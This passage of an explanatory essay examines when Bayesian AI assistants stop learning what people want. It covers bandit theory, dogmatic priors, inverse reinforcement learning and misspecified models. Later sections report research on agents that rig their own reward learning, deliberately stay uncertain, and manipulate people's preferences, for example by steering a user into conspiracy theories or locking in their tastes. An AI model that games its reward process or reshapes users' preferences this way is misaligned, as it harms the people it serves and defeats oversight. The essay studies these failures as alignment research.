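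Harrison and colleagues give a numerical example of this trap. At price $x$, a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9x$ under one hypothesis and $0.8-0.3x$ under the other. The best price is 0.78 under the first and 1.33 under the second. If the seller gives the second hypothesis a probability of 2/3, the average chance of a sale is $1-0.5x$, and a price of 1 maximises expected revenue from the next customer. But at that price the chance of a sale is one half under both hypotheses, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's probabilities, and the seller keeps charging 1 forever. Average revenue is 0.5 per customer, which is 8% below what the best price would bring in if the first hypothesis is true and 6% below if the second is.

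This seller is myopic, meaning it looks only at the next sale. Harrison and colleagues show that such a seller's prices can drift to the uninformative price from other starting beliefs too. McLennan's seller plans ahead and can still get stuck. An assistant could also get stuck by compromising. If it can't tell whether someone likes mild or very hot food, it may settle on medium, which both kinds of people half finish, so it doesn't learn which kind it is serving.

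David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer in 1988, and Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien in 1991, extended Rothschild's finding to fairly general sets of actions. They still assumed that the agent discounts future rewards and keeps making choices forever.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof of incomplete learning for discounted bandits in general, where following the Gittins index is optimal. They assume that the agent's belief about an option changes only when the agent tries it, and that earlier experiments don't affect what the next one will show. Their result covers Rothschild's, for two options that either succeed or fail, and a 1992 result by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram, for general rewards but only finitely many hypotheses. So discounting is enough to produce incomplete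 learning when the only evidence about an option comes from choosing it, even without coarse prices, two hypotheses or crossing demand curves.

#### When learning is complete

This result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, lists it as a myth that the Gittins rule always leads to incomplete learning, because F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the rule leads to complete learning without discounting. In the lunch example, the threshold $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ also approaches 0 as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, so any nonzero chance that the person loves the new dish justifies a trial once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

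Learning can also be complete when evidence arrives regardless of what the agent does. In *Learning with endogenous information*, Bose, Magdalinos and Makris (2021) study a firm that receives a stream of opportunities to adopt new technology and sees whether each one is profitable before deciding. The firm doesn't know how much its past innovation affects the profitability of later opportunities, but every opportunity gives it evidence, including the ones it turns down. They prove that the firm's belief converges to the truth exponentially fast. An assistant would be in a similar position if the person's friends kept serving the new dish at dinner and the assistant heard whether the person liked it.

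A third route is to avoid uninformative actions. Harrison and colleagues prove that if a seller only charges prices at which the two hypotheses' predicted sales rates differ by at least some fixed amount, its belief also converges exponentially fast. The seller gives up some revenue whenever this rule excludes the price that looks best.

### The good enough effect

In a bandit problem, an agent stops on the wrong option only after bad luck or an uninformative compromise. In a richer environment, a Bayesian agent can be guaranteed to stop exploring too early. Laurent Orseau proved this for agents that consider every environment a computer could simulate. He called it the "good enough effect" because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that the expected payoff doesn't justify more exploration.

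Leike states the theorem with value scaled so that 1 means receiving the highest possible reward at every step from now on. For any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives some weight to every computable environment, there is an environment in which, with probability one, the agent's value eventually stays exactly 1/2 below the best achievable value.

The proof starts with an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action, exploring, leads into a corridor where every reward is 0. The corridor lasts for the agent's effective horizon, which is the number of future steps that hold nearly all the discounted weight. (With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps hold 99% of it.) Exploring therefore has almost no value, and the corridor is longer the later the agent enters it.

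Suppose that the agent explored this environment infinitely often. The true value of its plan at the start of each trip down the corridor would tend towards zero. Bayesian agents learn to predict the value of their own behaviour, so the agent's estimate of that value would also fall towards zero. But the environment is deterministic and the agent has seen nothing to contradict it, so the agent still assigns it at least its prior probability $w$. The agent could collect 1/2 each time in that environment, so its estimate must stay at or above $w/2$. This contradicts the fall towards zero, so the agent must stop exploring at some time $t_0$.

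The last step uses a second environment that matches the first until $t_0$, after which exploring leads to a reward of 1 forever. An agent that no longer explores cannot tell the two apart, so it collects 1/2 at every step even though 1 is available.

The equivalent for someone's tastes would be a person who disliked the new dish all year and came to love it the week after the assistant stopped trying. The theorem guarantees only that each such agent has at least one environment like this. Because the switch has to come after that particular agent's stopping time, the theorem doesn't show how often an agent would meet such an environment in practice. It does show that a very broad prior, with no possibility ruled out, isn't enough to keep a discounting agent exploring.

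### Dogmatic priors

Some priors prevent exploration from the start. Leike and Hutter (2015) construct one, the dogmatic prior, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They work with AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior covers all computable environments, but note that the problem affects Bayesian agents much more generally.

Pick any computable policy, however bad, and suppose that the agent gives most of its probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. The first time it deviates, every later reward is 0. The rest of the probability goes to an ordinary mixture of environments. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the agent's belief while it obeys is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ on the punishing world and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ on the ordinary mixture, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. Since rewards never exceed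 1, deviating can be worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1<\varepsilon$$

So the agent keeps obeying as long as it expects obedience to yield more than $\varepsilon$. The two worlds look identical to an agent that obeys, so nothing it sees while obeying changes their relative probabilities.

An assistant could hold a belief like this about lunch. Suppose it is 95% sure that ordering anything unfamiliar would upset the person so badly that every later lunch would be worth 0. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, the usual is worth 0.5 and an unfamiliar dish at most 0.05. A peaceful lunch of the usual is equally likely whether or not the fear is justified, so these lunches never change the 95% estimate. Patience doesn't help either. A higher discount factor lowered the earlier threshold because a failed trial lost only one lunch,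 but here the assistant believes a failed trial would lose every later lunch.

Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit option with a reward above zero, or in any loop that gives some reward. In a task where the agent gets a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, the prior can make it follow a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, which is worse than guessing. The agent escapes if it cares only about the next step, because then the bad future it expects if it deviates has no effect on its choice. A Bayes-optimal agent also learns to act optimally if there are finitely many situations, it can always get back to each of them, and its effective horizon keeps growing. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent if the horizon stays bounded.

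A dogmatic prior seems an unlikely choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that it should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural prior would be. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and program length depends on the programming language. A dogmatic prior corresponds to an odd language, but the ordinary language can be translated into it with only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Leike and Hutter also describe a serious but failed attempt to identify a natural programming language mathematically. An assistant's prior wouldn't need to be so contrived. Designers who wanted the assistant never to upset anyone might give it a strong expectation that unfamiliar actions will go badly, and normal use would give it no reason to doubt that expectation.

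Extra exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, eases the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

### Too little exploration for the usual guarantees

Computer scientists often want a stronger guarantee from a learning algorithm than good average performance under a prior. One such guarantee is called PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct" in a Markov decision process, which is a standard model of acting step by step. An algorithm meets this standard if, whatever the true environment, with high probability it performs close to the optimum on all but a limited number of steps. That limit can grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, show that Bayes-optimal exploration doesn't meet this standard and may never find the optimal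 policy.

Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus to options they have tried only a few times. Kolter and Ng prove that if the bonus after $n$ trials shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, then in some environment the algorithm has a more than 15% chance of staying worse than optimal by at least a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps. Their example has the same structure as the lunch problem, with one option that pays off at random and another whose known payoff is slightly below the first option's average.

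After 100 coin flips that each pay 0 or 1, the average payoff is typically off by about 0.05, and this error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of flips. An exploration bonus of $1/n$ is only 0.01 after 100 flips, which is too small to offset a typical unlucky run. An agent using this bonus can therefore switch to an option with a known payoff when the coin is better, and it then gets no more data about the coin. Kolter and Ng find that a bonus proportional to $1/n$ is enough to match the Bayes-optimal agent closely, so the Bayes-optimal agent's incentive to explore also fades too fast to prevent this mistake.

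In exchange, the Bayesian agent gains speed. Kolter and Ng's algorithm, which uses such a bonus, comes within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy after a number of mistakes that grows with the number of situations $S$ and with $1/\epsilon^2$. The comparable limit for standard PAC-MDP algorithms grew with $S^2$ and $1/\epsilon^3$. Kolter and Ng explain that an agent aiming at the Bayesian standard only has to learn enough that further updates couldn't add much reward, and doesn't have to learn how the world really works.

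*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) reports that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore far too much and earn little reward for a long time. Researchers who proposed these algorithms have rarely published experiments, or have tuned the algorithms in ways that cancel the guarantee. An assistant that met the PAC-MDP standard would have a person try new dishes for a very long time, including many it already had good reason to think they would hate.

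### Is stopping a failure?

The fourth premise of the argument about confident agents was that if the agent's belief is wrong, nothing then corrects it. The theorems support this for an agent that gets evidence only by exploring. But the agent is right to stop according to its own prior, so it isn't obvious what has gone wrong.

If the assistant gives each of 100 people an 8% chance of loving the new dish, and that prior is accurate, 8 of them love it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one trial enough to settle the question, a trial would gain each of those 8 people 5 units of discounted value, 40 in total. The other 92 would each lose half a unit on a bad lunch, 46 in total. Stopping is therefore better for the group, even though 8 people would have been better off with a trial. It is also rational, because the assistant can't tell who those 8 are, and no other policy does better on average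 with the same information.

That defence depends on two numbers that the agent didn't get from the people it serves. One is the discount factor. If these people care about lunches a year from now nearly as much as tomorrow's, then 0.9 is wrong. At 0.99, each of the 8 people would gain 50 and the other 92 would still lose half a unit each, so the trials would be well worth it. An assistant that stopped at 8% would then be failing by the people's own standard, however well it handled the evidence, because its designer set the discount factor too low.

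The defence also depends on the agent's prior, and here Leike and Hutter's results weaken it considerably. They show that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can be made as close to Bayes-optimal as one likes by choosing a suitable prior. Calling an agent optimal by its own prior therefore means very little until someone has shown that the prior is reasonable. The 2019 survey of two-armed bandits makes the milder point that a Bayes-optimal design doesn't necessarily achieve the most successes in the agent's actual situation, and that other designs do better in some situations.

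One could instead judge the agent against the true environment and require it to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in the long run it does as well as an agent that knew that environment. The agent in the good enough effect plainly fails this test, but Leike and Hutter doubt that it is the right test. An agent can pass by walking into a trap, because once the damage is done, no agent could do better from there. Passing can also require exploration that the agent itself considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Both are serious defects for an assistant that serves people, and Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be.

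A more modest test is whether the agent makes mistakes about as often as it expects to. The assistant that judged lunches by leftovers gave up on the new dish with a one in seven chance of being wrong, which was accurate as long as 40% of people really do love the dish. Suppose the true figure is 80%. The assistant still gives up after one bad sign and still thinks it has a one in seven chance of being wrong, but it is now wrong in half of the cases where it gives up. An assistant that serves just one of these people will never find out, because it has stopped ordering the dish. A company that ran thousands of such assistants could find out, because about 60% of its customers would settle on the new dish, rather than the 30% implied by the prior.

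## Can uncertainty about human preferences shrink to almost nothing?

The argument that a confident agent stops exploring begins with the premise that evidence makes the agent confident about what people want. Whether it does depends on what the preferences are like. A person's preferences may stay fixed or change, their behaviour may or may not reveal them, and the agent's own actions may alter them. Assume for now that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. (An agent can also become confident in a false model, which is a separate problem.)

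### Fixed preferences that the evidence reveals

Suppose a person's enjoyment of a dish is a fixed number $x$, and after each lunch the assistant gets a rating equal to $x$ plus independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. If the assistant's prior for $x$ is normal with variance $v_0$, its posterior variance $v_n$ after $n$ ratings satisfies

$$\frac{1}{v_n}=\frac{1}{v_0}+n$$

With a vague prior (a large $v_0$), the variance is about $1/n$. For example, if $v_0$ is 100, it falls to about 0.1 after ten ratings and 0.001 after a thousand.

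Uncertainty falls much faster when there are only a few possibilities. The assistant that judged lunches by leftovers had two hypotheses and a sign that was right 80% of the time. Over 20 lunches, a person who loves the dish typically leaves 16 clean plates and 4 half-full ones. These results raise the odds that they love it from 2:3 to about 11,000,000:1.

The agent never reaches complete certainty in either case, but it can lose its reason to explore while still well short of it. For the earlier plan worth 1 on average, six ratings are enough to reduce the spread to 0.41. If the estimate stays at 1, a question that loses 0.001 is no longer worth asking at that point.

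Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that beliefs settle on the truth under very general conditions, which Miller (2018) sets out in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. The true preferences must be drawn from the agent's prior, and the agent must then see independent observations that all come from the same distribution. The preferences must also be identifiable, meaning that different preferences produce different distributions of evidence. With probability one, the posterior then concentrates around the truth as observations accumulate. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) restates the theorem in a form where the posterior variance also goes to zero.

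These conditions rule out some ordinary situations. An assistant that has given up on a dish gets no more ratings of it. Ratings can also share an error. If the person politely adds the same unknown amount to every rating, and the assistant's variance for that amount is 0.25, then its variance for $x$ is about $0.25+1/n$. More ratings shrink the $1/n$ term toward zero but don't reduce the 0.25, because the assistant only sees enjoyment and politeness added together.

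The phrase "with probability one" also refers to probability under the agent's own prior. Miller discusses an old criticism that uses a prior with all its weight on a single value. The theorem holds for that prior but doesn't help if the true value is different. Miller explains that when a finite list of numbers describes the preferences, a prior spread over every possible list leaves only a negligible set of exceptions. But when the description needs infinitely many numbers, the exceptions can be very numerous even for a prior that looks sensible. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) adds that the theorem doesn't identify the exceptions, so nobody can use it to check a particular case. The guarantee is therefore much more reassuring for a taste in lunches on a five-point scale than for everything a person cares about.

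### Preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal

An assistant rarely gets ratings, so it often has to infer what people want from what they do. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given behavior is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a central difficulty. The set always includes the reward function that gives every outcome the same score, because any behavior is optimal under that function.

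People's mistakes make the problem easier. If someone errs more often when two options are close, then the frequency of each choice shows how far apart the options are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people who choose roughly in this way, and suppose that the observer knows exactly how often they take each action in each situation. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, the observer needs $nk$ rewards. The frequencies supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since they add up to 1 in each situation, so $n$ unknowns remain. Cao and colleagues prove that the following reward functions all fit:

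$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $\lambda$ is how random their choices are, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to situation $s'$. The function $v$ gives the value of being in each situation, and any choice of $v$ is allowed.

For example, suppose someone usually picks a salad over a burger. They may enjoy the salad itself, which is worth 1 to them, compared with 0 for the burger. Or they may dislike eating the salad, at −1, but feel better all afternoon, which is worth 2. Ignoring discounting within a day, the salad is worth 1 more than the burger in both cases. The person therefore mistakenly orders the burger equally often under both explanations, so an assistant could watch a million of these lunches without getting any closer to knowing which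 is right.

But suppose the person plans to sleep through the afternoon. If they enjoy salad, they will still want it, but if they eat it for the sake of the afternoon, they won't. We can therefore learn more from one well-chosen day than from the million lunches. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing behavior under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether the environments of two people who share a reward function differ enough for this.

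The method with discount factors works only if the observer knows them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that wrong discount factors can exclude the true reward function from the set that fits the observed behavior. In its experiments, though, only a small set of discount factors fit the behavior when there were enough people with different horizons.

Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, either from demonstrations or from comparisons between sequences of events. It also analyses how much the ambiguity matters for particular tasks. If the same lunch is best under every remaining reward function,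 the assistant can leave the ambiguity unresolved.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows roughly how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so an observer who sees only behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

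Someone who orders salad every day may like salad and choose well. Or they may hate salad and reliably choose whatever they like least, or have no preferences and order it out of habit. In the choice rule from earlier, the probability of choosing $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,r(c))$, so changing the signs of both $\beta$ and $r$ turns the salad-lover into the salad-hater without changing any of the probabilities.

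Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify someone's preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The habit explanation is little more than that description, so it is close to the minimum length, while a realistic account of someone's desires and biases is longer. The salad-hater is about as simple as the salad-lover, because the program only needs to reverse two signs. The argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody has precisely defined "reasonable".

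New environments don't help here as they did with the afternoon nap, because a person who always chooses what they like least would do so in a new environment too. Asking questions doesn't help either, because an answer is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, such as which choices count as mistakes, and can't get them from observation alone.

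This result is easy to overstate. We can reasonably rule out the salad-hater by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. The difficult cases are those where sensible people would make different assumptions. Someone who decides every morning to give up cake and eats it every afternoon may really want the cake, or may really want to give it up but lack the willpower. Ten years of this behaviour would fit both explanations. If the assistant's designers assume that afternoon choices show what people want, the assistant will become very confident that this person wants cake, even though the evidence never favoured that explanation over the other.

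### Uncertainty that nothing will resolve

An honest agent in this position stays uncertain, so the first premise fails. But it still has no reason to explore if no action would help it distinguish between the remaining possibilities. The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such an agent averages over those possibilities and then acts as if the average were its goal.

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the person loves coriander, which would make it worth 1, or hates it, which would make it worth −2. If no question or observation could tell these apart, adding coriander is worth −0.5 on average. The assistant leaves it out every day, exactly as it would if it were certain that the person mildly disliked it. In general, if $p_i$ is the probability of reward function $U_i$, the agent maximises

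$$\bar U(a)=\sum_i p_i\,U_i(a)$$

As long as the probabilities can't change, $\bar U$ is a single fixed function. (Yudkowsky's target is the hope that uncertainty about its goal would make an agent defer to people.)

This assistant could still change its mind if a new kind of evidence appeared, unlike one that was certain of a mild dislike. An agent may also believe that no experiment would be informative only because it hasn't thought of the right one. For example, the two explanations of the salad look impossible to tell apart until someone thinks of the nap. The average gives the agent no reason to look for more experiments.

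### Preferences that change

People's tastes also change, so old evidence about them goes out of date. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence for such changes. Hunger changes how people weigh risk and delay. Adolescents respond strongly to novelty and to their peers, and older people put more weight on close relationships. Values also differ between generations.

To see what this does to the agent's uncertainty, suppose that the person's enjoyment of the dish changes by a random amount between lunches, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.01. Each rating still has a noise variance of 1. If the assistant's variance after one rating is $v$, it rises to $v+0.01$ before the next lunch. The next rating then reduces it to

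$$\frac{v+0.01}{v+1.01}$$

The variance stops falling when this equals $v$, which gives

$$v^2+0.01\,v-0.01=0,\qquad v=\frac{-0.01+\sqrt{0.0401}}{2}\approx 0.095$$

At that level, each rating removes exactly as much uncertainty as the change in taste adds. The table compares this case with that of a fixed taste, starting from a vague prior.

| Ratings so far | Variance if the taste is fixed | Variance if the taste drifts |
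|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

However long the assistant watches, it never knows the current taste better than it would know a fixed one after ten or eleven ratings. For small drifts, the floor on its uncertainty is close to the square root of the drift variance times the noise variance. Getting ten ratings in the same period cuts the drift variance between ratings to a tenth, which lowers the floor to 0.031. If the drift variance is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001 per lunch, the floor is about 0.01. Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values, such as security and benevolence, as much more persistent than immediate wants. An agent could therefore become nearly sure that someone values their health while remaining unsure what they want for lunch.

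If the ratings stop, the variance grows by 0.01 with each lunch. After 90 lunches without a rating, it is back to about 1, roughly where it was after the first rating.

This growth makes exploring worthwhile again, so a confident assistant stops exploring only for a while. For the plan worth 1 on average, even perfect information is worth only about 0.00005 at the floor, so an assistant that loses 0.001 by asking doesn't ask. After 41 lunches without a rating, the variance passes about 0.50, and the answer to one noisy question becomes worth more than 0.001 for the next decision alone. The assistant then asks, and its variance falls to about 0.34. If its estimate is still 1, it is ready to ask again 17 lunches later. It would usually ask sooner if it also counted the benefit to later decisions.

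This only works if the agent's model includes the drift. An agent that treats tastes as fixed will compute a variance of $1/n$ and grow more confident even as the person's taste moves away from its estimate. Under a model with unlimited drift, old evidence eventually becomes worthless, which is too pessimistic for tastes that vary around a stable average.

### Preferences the agent can influence

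So far, the agent's actions have affected only what it learns, but an assistant that serves the same dish every day may also change what the person likes. Even asking can have this effect. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when its results were presented as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical. They also describe evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. An assistant that asks "the usual, or the new one?" may therefore help create the preference it records.

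#### Choosing what to learn

An agent can also steer what it learns without changing anyone's tastes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt the career recommended by the first parent they ask. Their mother would say banker and their father would say doctor. If banking brings rewards more easily, a child who knows this and wants as much reward as possible will ask their mother. The paper calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choices can change what it expects to learn on average. Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed fact isn't riggable, because the agent's present belief equals the average of its possible later beliefs, whichever question it asks.

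In one experiment, simulated agents learned to navigate a small grid, with money worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The mother's answer counted as the correct one. Even when the agent knew that she would say banker and the father would say doctor, it still went to ask her, because its reward function would be set only when it heard the answer. It scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. The agent gained no information by asking, even though its behavior looked like exploration.

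When both parents would have said doctor, the agent asked neither. It kept its reward function split evenly between the two careers and took the money, which scored 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct reward function. The agent stayed uncertain on purpose, because the correct reward function would have been harder to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward function to something the agent can't affect. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it has an incentive to write its own. Telling it to maximise what that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on removes this incentive. The agents with a version of this fix avoided both mistakes. But Armstrong and colleagues also say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to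 rule out rigging therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, which is hard to combine with letting people change their minds.

#### Changing what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider agents that can change people's preferences. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this now and would score the first exposure at −100. Once he has changed, he scores each further exposure at 100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, over three or more steps, it will always choose to convert him. After that, everything Bob does confirms that he wants conspiracy theories, and the system is right to be confident that he does.

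The system could instead keep using the preferences Bob started with, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned them, it will work to keep him one, even if he later begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They point out that relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, since Bob may repeat the preference the system has maintained.

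Lock-in also removes the floor in the drift calculation. The floor exists because the person's taste keeps changing, so an assistant that could stop those changes would reduce its variance towards zero. It would benefit because it could then choose correctly without asking. An assistant that serves the person's usual order every day and talks them out of everything else may end up with accurate beliefs about a taste it has kept from developing.

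Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for. They find that each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest requires the system to do at least as well as it would by doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. Shortening the system's planning horizon can remove some reasons to influence people but leaves others, such as the immediate reward from clickbait.

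Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should instead regulate how a system affects people's preferences over time, for example by limiting manipulation and favouring changes that people endorse on reflection. This is a more promising aim than certainty, but someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. Bob would give different answers before and after his preferences changed, and learning more about either version of him wouldn't settle which one the system should serve.

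## What if the agent's model of people is wrong, and can it allow for that?

An agent's model of a person is misspecified if the truth is not on its list of hypotheses. The agent can then be wrong about the person however much evidence it gets, even if that evidence is representative. Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses on the list, so more evidence usually makes the agent more confident in a false one.

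Suppose a person drinks tea on 60% of mornings and coffee on the rest. The assistant considers only two possibilities, that they choose tea 30% of the time or 80% of the time, and starts with even odds. In 100 mornings it typically sees 60 teas and 40 coffees, which leaves the odds in favour of 80% at

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{40}\approx 6{,}200$$

So the assistant is now more than 99.9% sure of something false.

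Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to learners like this. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up on the hypotheses nearest the truth, even if none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for models too complex for a finite list of numbers to describe. "Nearest" here refers to a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p(x)$ is how often $x$ really happens and $h(x)$ is how often it would happen under a hypothesis, the divergence is

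$$K(h)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{h(x)}$$

It comes to 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.192 for the 30% one. The logarithm of the odds grows by the difference, 0.087, on an average morning. After 1,000 mornings the typical odds are about $10^{38}$ to 1 in favor of the 80% hypothesis.

A small change in the person's habits can reverse the conclusion. If they drank tea half the time, 100 typical mornings would leave the assistant sure that the rate was 30%, at odds of about 800,000 to 1. Chance can also reverse the conclusion, at least temporarily. If they drank tea 60% of the time, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that the first 100 mornings included few enough teas to favor 30%.

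Berk also found that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. For example, suppose the assistant considers only two possible chances that the person picks tea, 25% and 75%, and the true chance is 50%. Each tea multiplies the odds in favor of 75% by 3, and each coffee divides them by 3. After 100 mornings, a lead of ten for either drink is normal, and that lead makes the odds about 59,000 to 1 in favor of the matching hypothesis. The assistant will keep swinging between near-certainty in 25% and near-certainty in 75% forever.

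A false belief does harm only if it leads to the wrong action. Suppose that brewing tea before the person comes downstairs is worth 1 if they want tea and −2 if they want coffee, while waiting to see is worth 0. Brewing is worth 0.4 on average if the person wants tea on 80% of mornings, but −0.2 at the true rate of 60%. The assistant brews every morning, and on four mornings out of ten the person wants coffee. By the assistant's own calculation, learning which of its two hypotheses is right would be worth about 0.0002 a morning. Learning the true rate would be worth 0.2, over a thousand times as much. People's reactions can correct an agent that has stopped exploring, but this assistant stays wrong even though it sees every reaction.

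### When the agent chooses its own evidence

The tea arrives whatever the assistant does, but when an agent's choices determine what it sees, a misspecified model can have stranger effects. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, give the example of a seller who can charge a low, middle or high price and considers two theories of demand, both false. The numbers below are average profits on a scale they chose to keep the algebra simple.

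| Price | Profit under theory A | Profit under theory B | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

A seller who believes theory A charges the high price and expects a result of 1. The true result is −1.3, which is closer to the −3 that theory B predicts, so the seller gradually moves towards B and lowers the price. At the low price, the true result is closer to A's prediction, so the seller gradually moves back towards A and raises the price. The seller can't tell the theories apart at the middle price, which is like the uninformative price in Harrison and colleagues' example.

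Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price, while a sufficiently patient one never settles. When the patient seller is unsure which theory is right, it always expects a large gain from finding out, so it keeps experimenting. But the middle price is actually the best, and the seller earns 1 less whenever it charges either of the others. An assistant would make the same mistake if it were sure that someone loved either very hot or very mild curry when they actually preferred medium. It would keep serving them curries they disliked, and would do so for longer if it cared more about their future lunches.

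In the earlier bandit examples, an assistant that overrated a new dish kept ordering it and so found out its mistake, but an assistant with a misspecified model may never find out. Suppose it sees noisy ratings and believes the dish is worth either 0 or 1 on average, when the dish is really worth 0.6. Since 0.6 is closer to 1, the assistant may become convinced that the dish is worth 1 and order it forever, even if the usual dish is worth 0.8. If the new dish is really worth 0.45, the assistant is certain to give it up eventually, even if the usual dish is worth only 0.2. Fudenberg and colleagues' result holds at any discount rate, so patience doesn't prevent either mistake.

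Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such learners can end up. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent takes the best action given its belief, and that belief fits the data the action produces as closely as the agent's model allows. The definition doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take, beyond what its model already assumes.

One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises them, and watches them perform again. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that without feedback the second performance would be like the first. If the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises the rest, students improve by about 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and get worse by the same amount after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism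 works, and starts criticising some good performances too. An assistant that brings someone chocolate whenever they seem low could make the same mistake and conclude that chocolate cures bad moods.

An instructor who chose between praise and criticism by tossing a coin would see no difference between them, because both groups of students would start out average. But if the instructor then went back to choosing based on each performance, and pooled all of the data, the same error would gradually return. Experimenting can therefore give the right answer for a while without correcting the model.

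### Mistaking means for ends

An assistant can also be wrong about why people choose what they do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

This is the same ambiguity as with the salad and the afternoon, except that the earlier assistant kept both explanations open. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people short sequences of events and ask which they prefer, assuming they add up the rewards within each sequence. But people also consider what each sequence leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, the method, given unlimited comparisons between single steps, learns a reward function equal to long-run value, up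 to a constant. It therefore treats Alice's vegetables as something she wants for their own sake.

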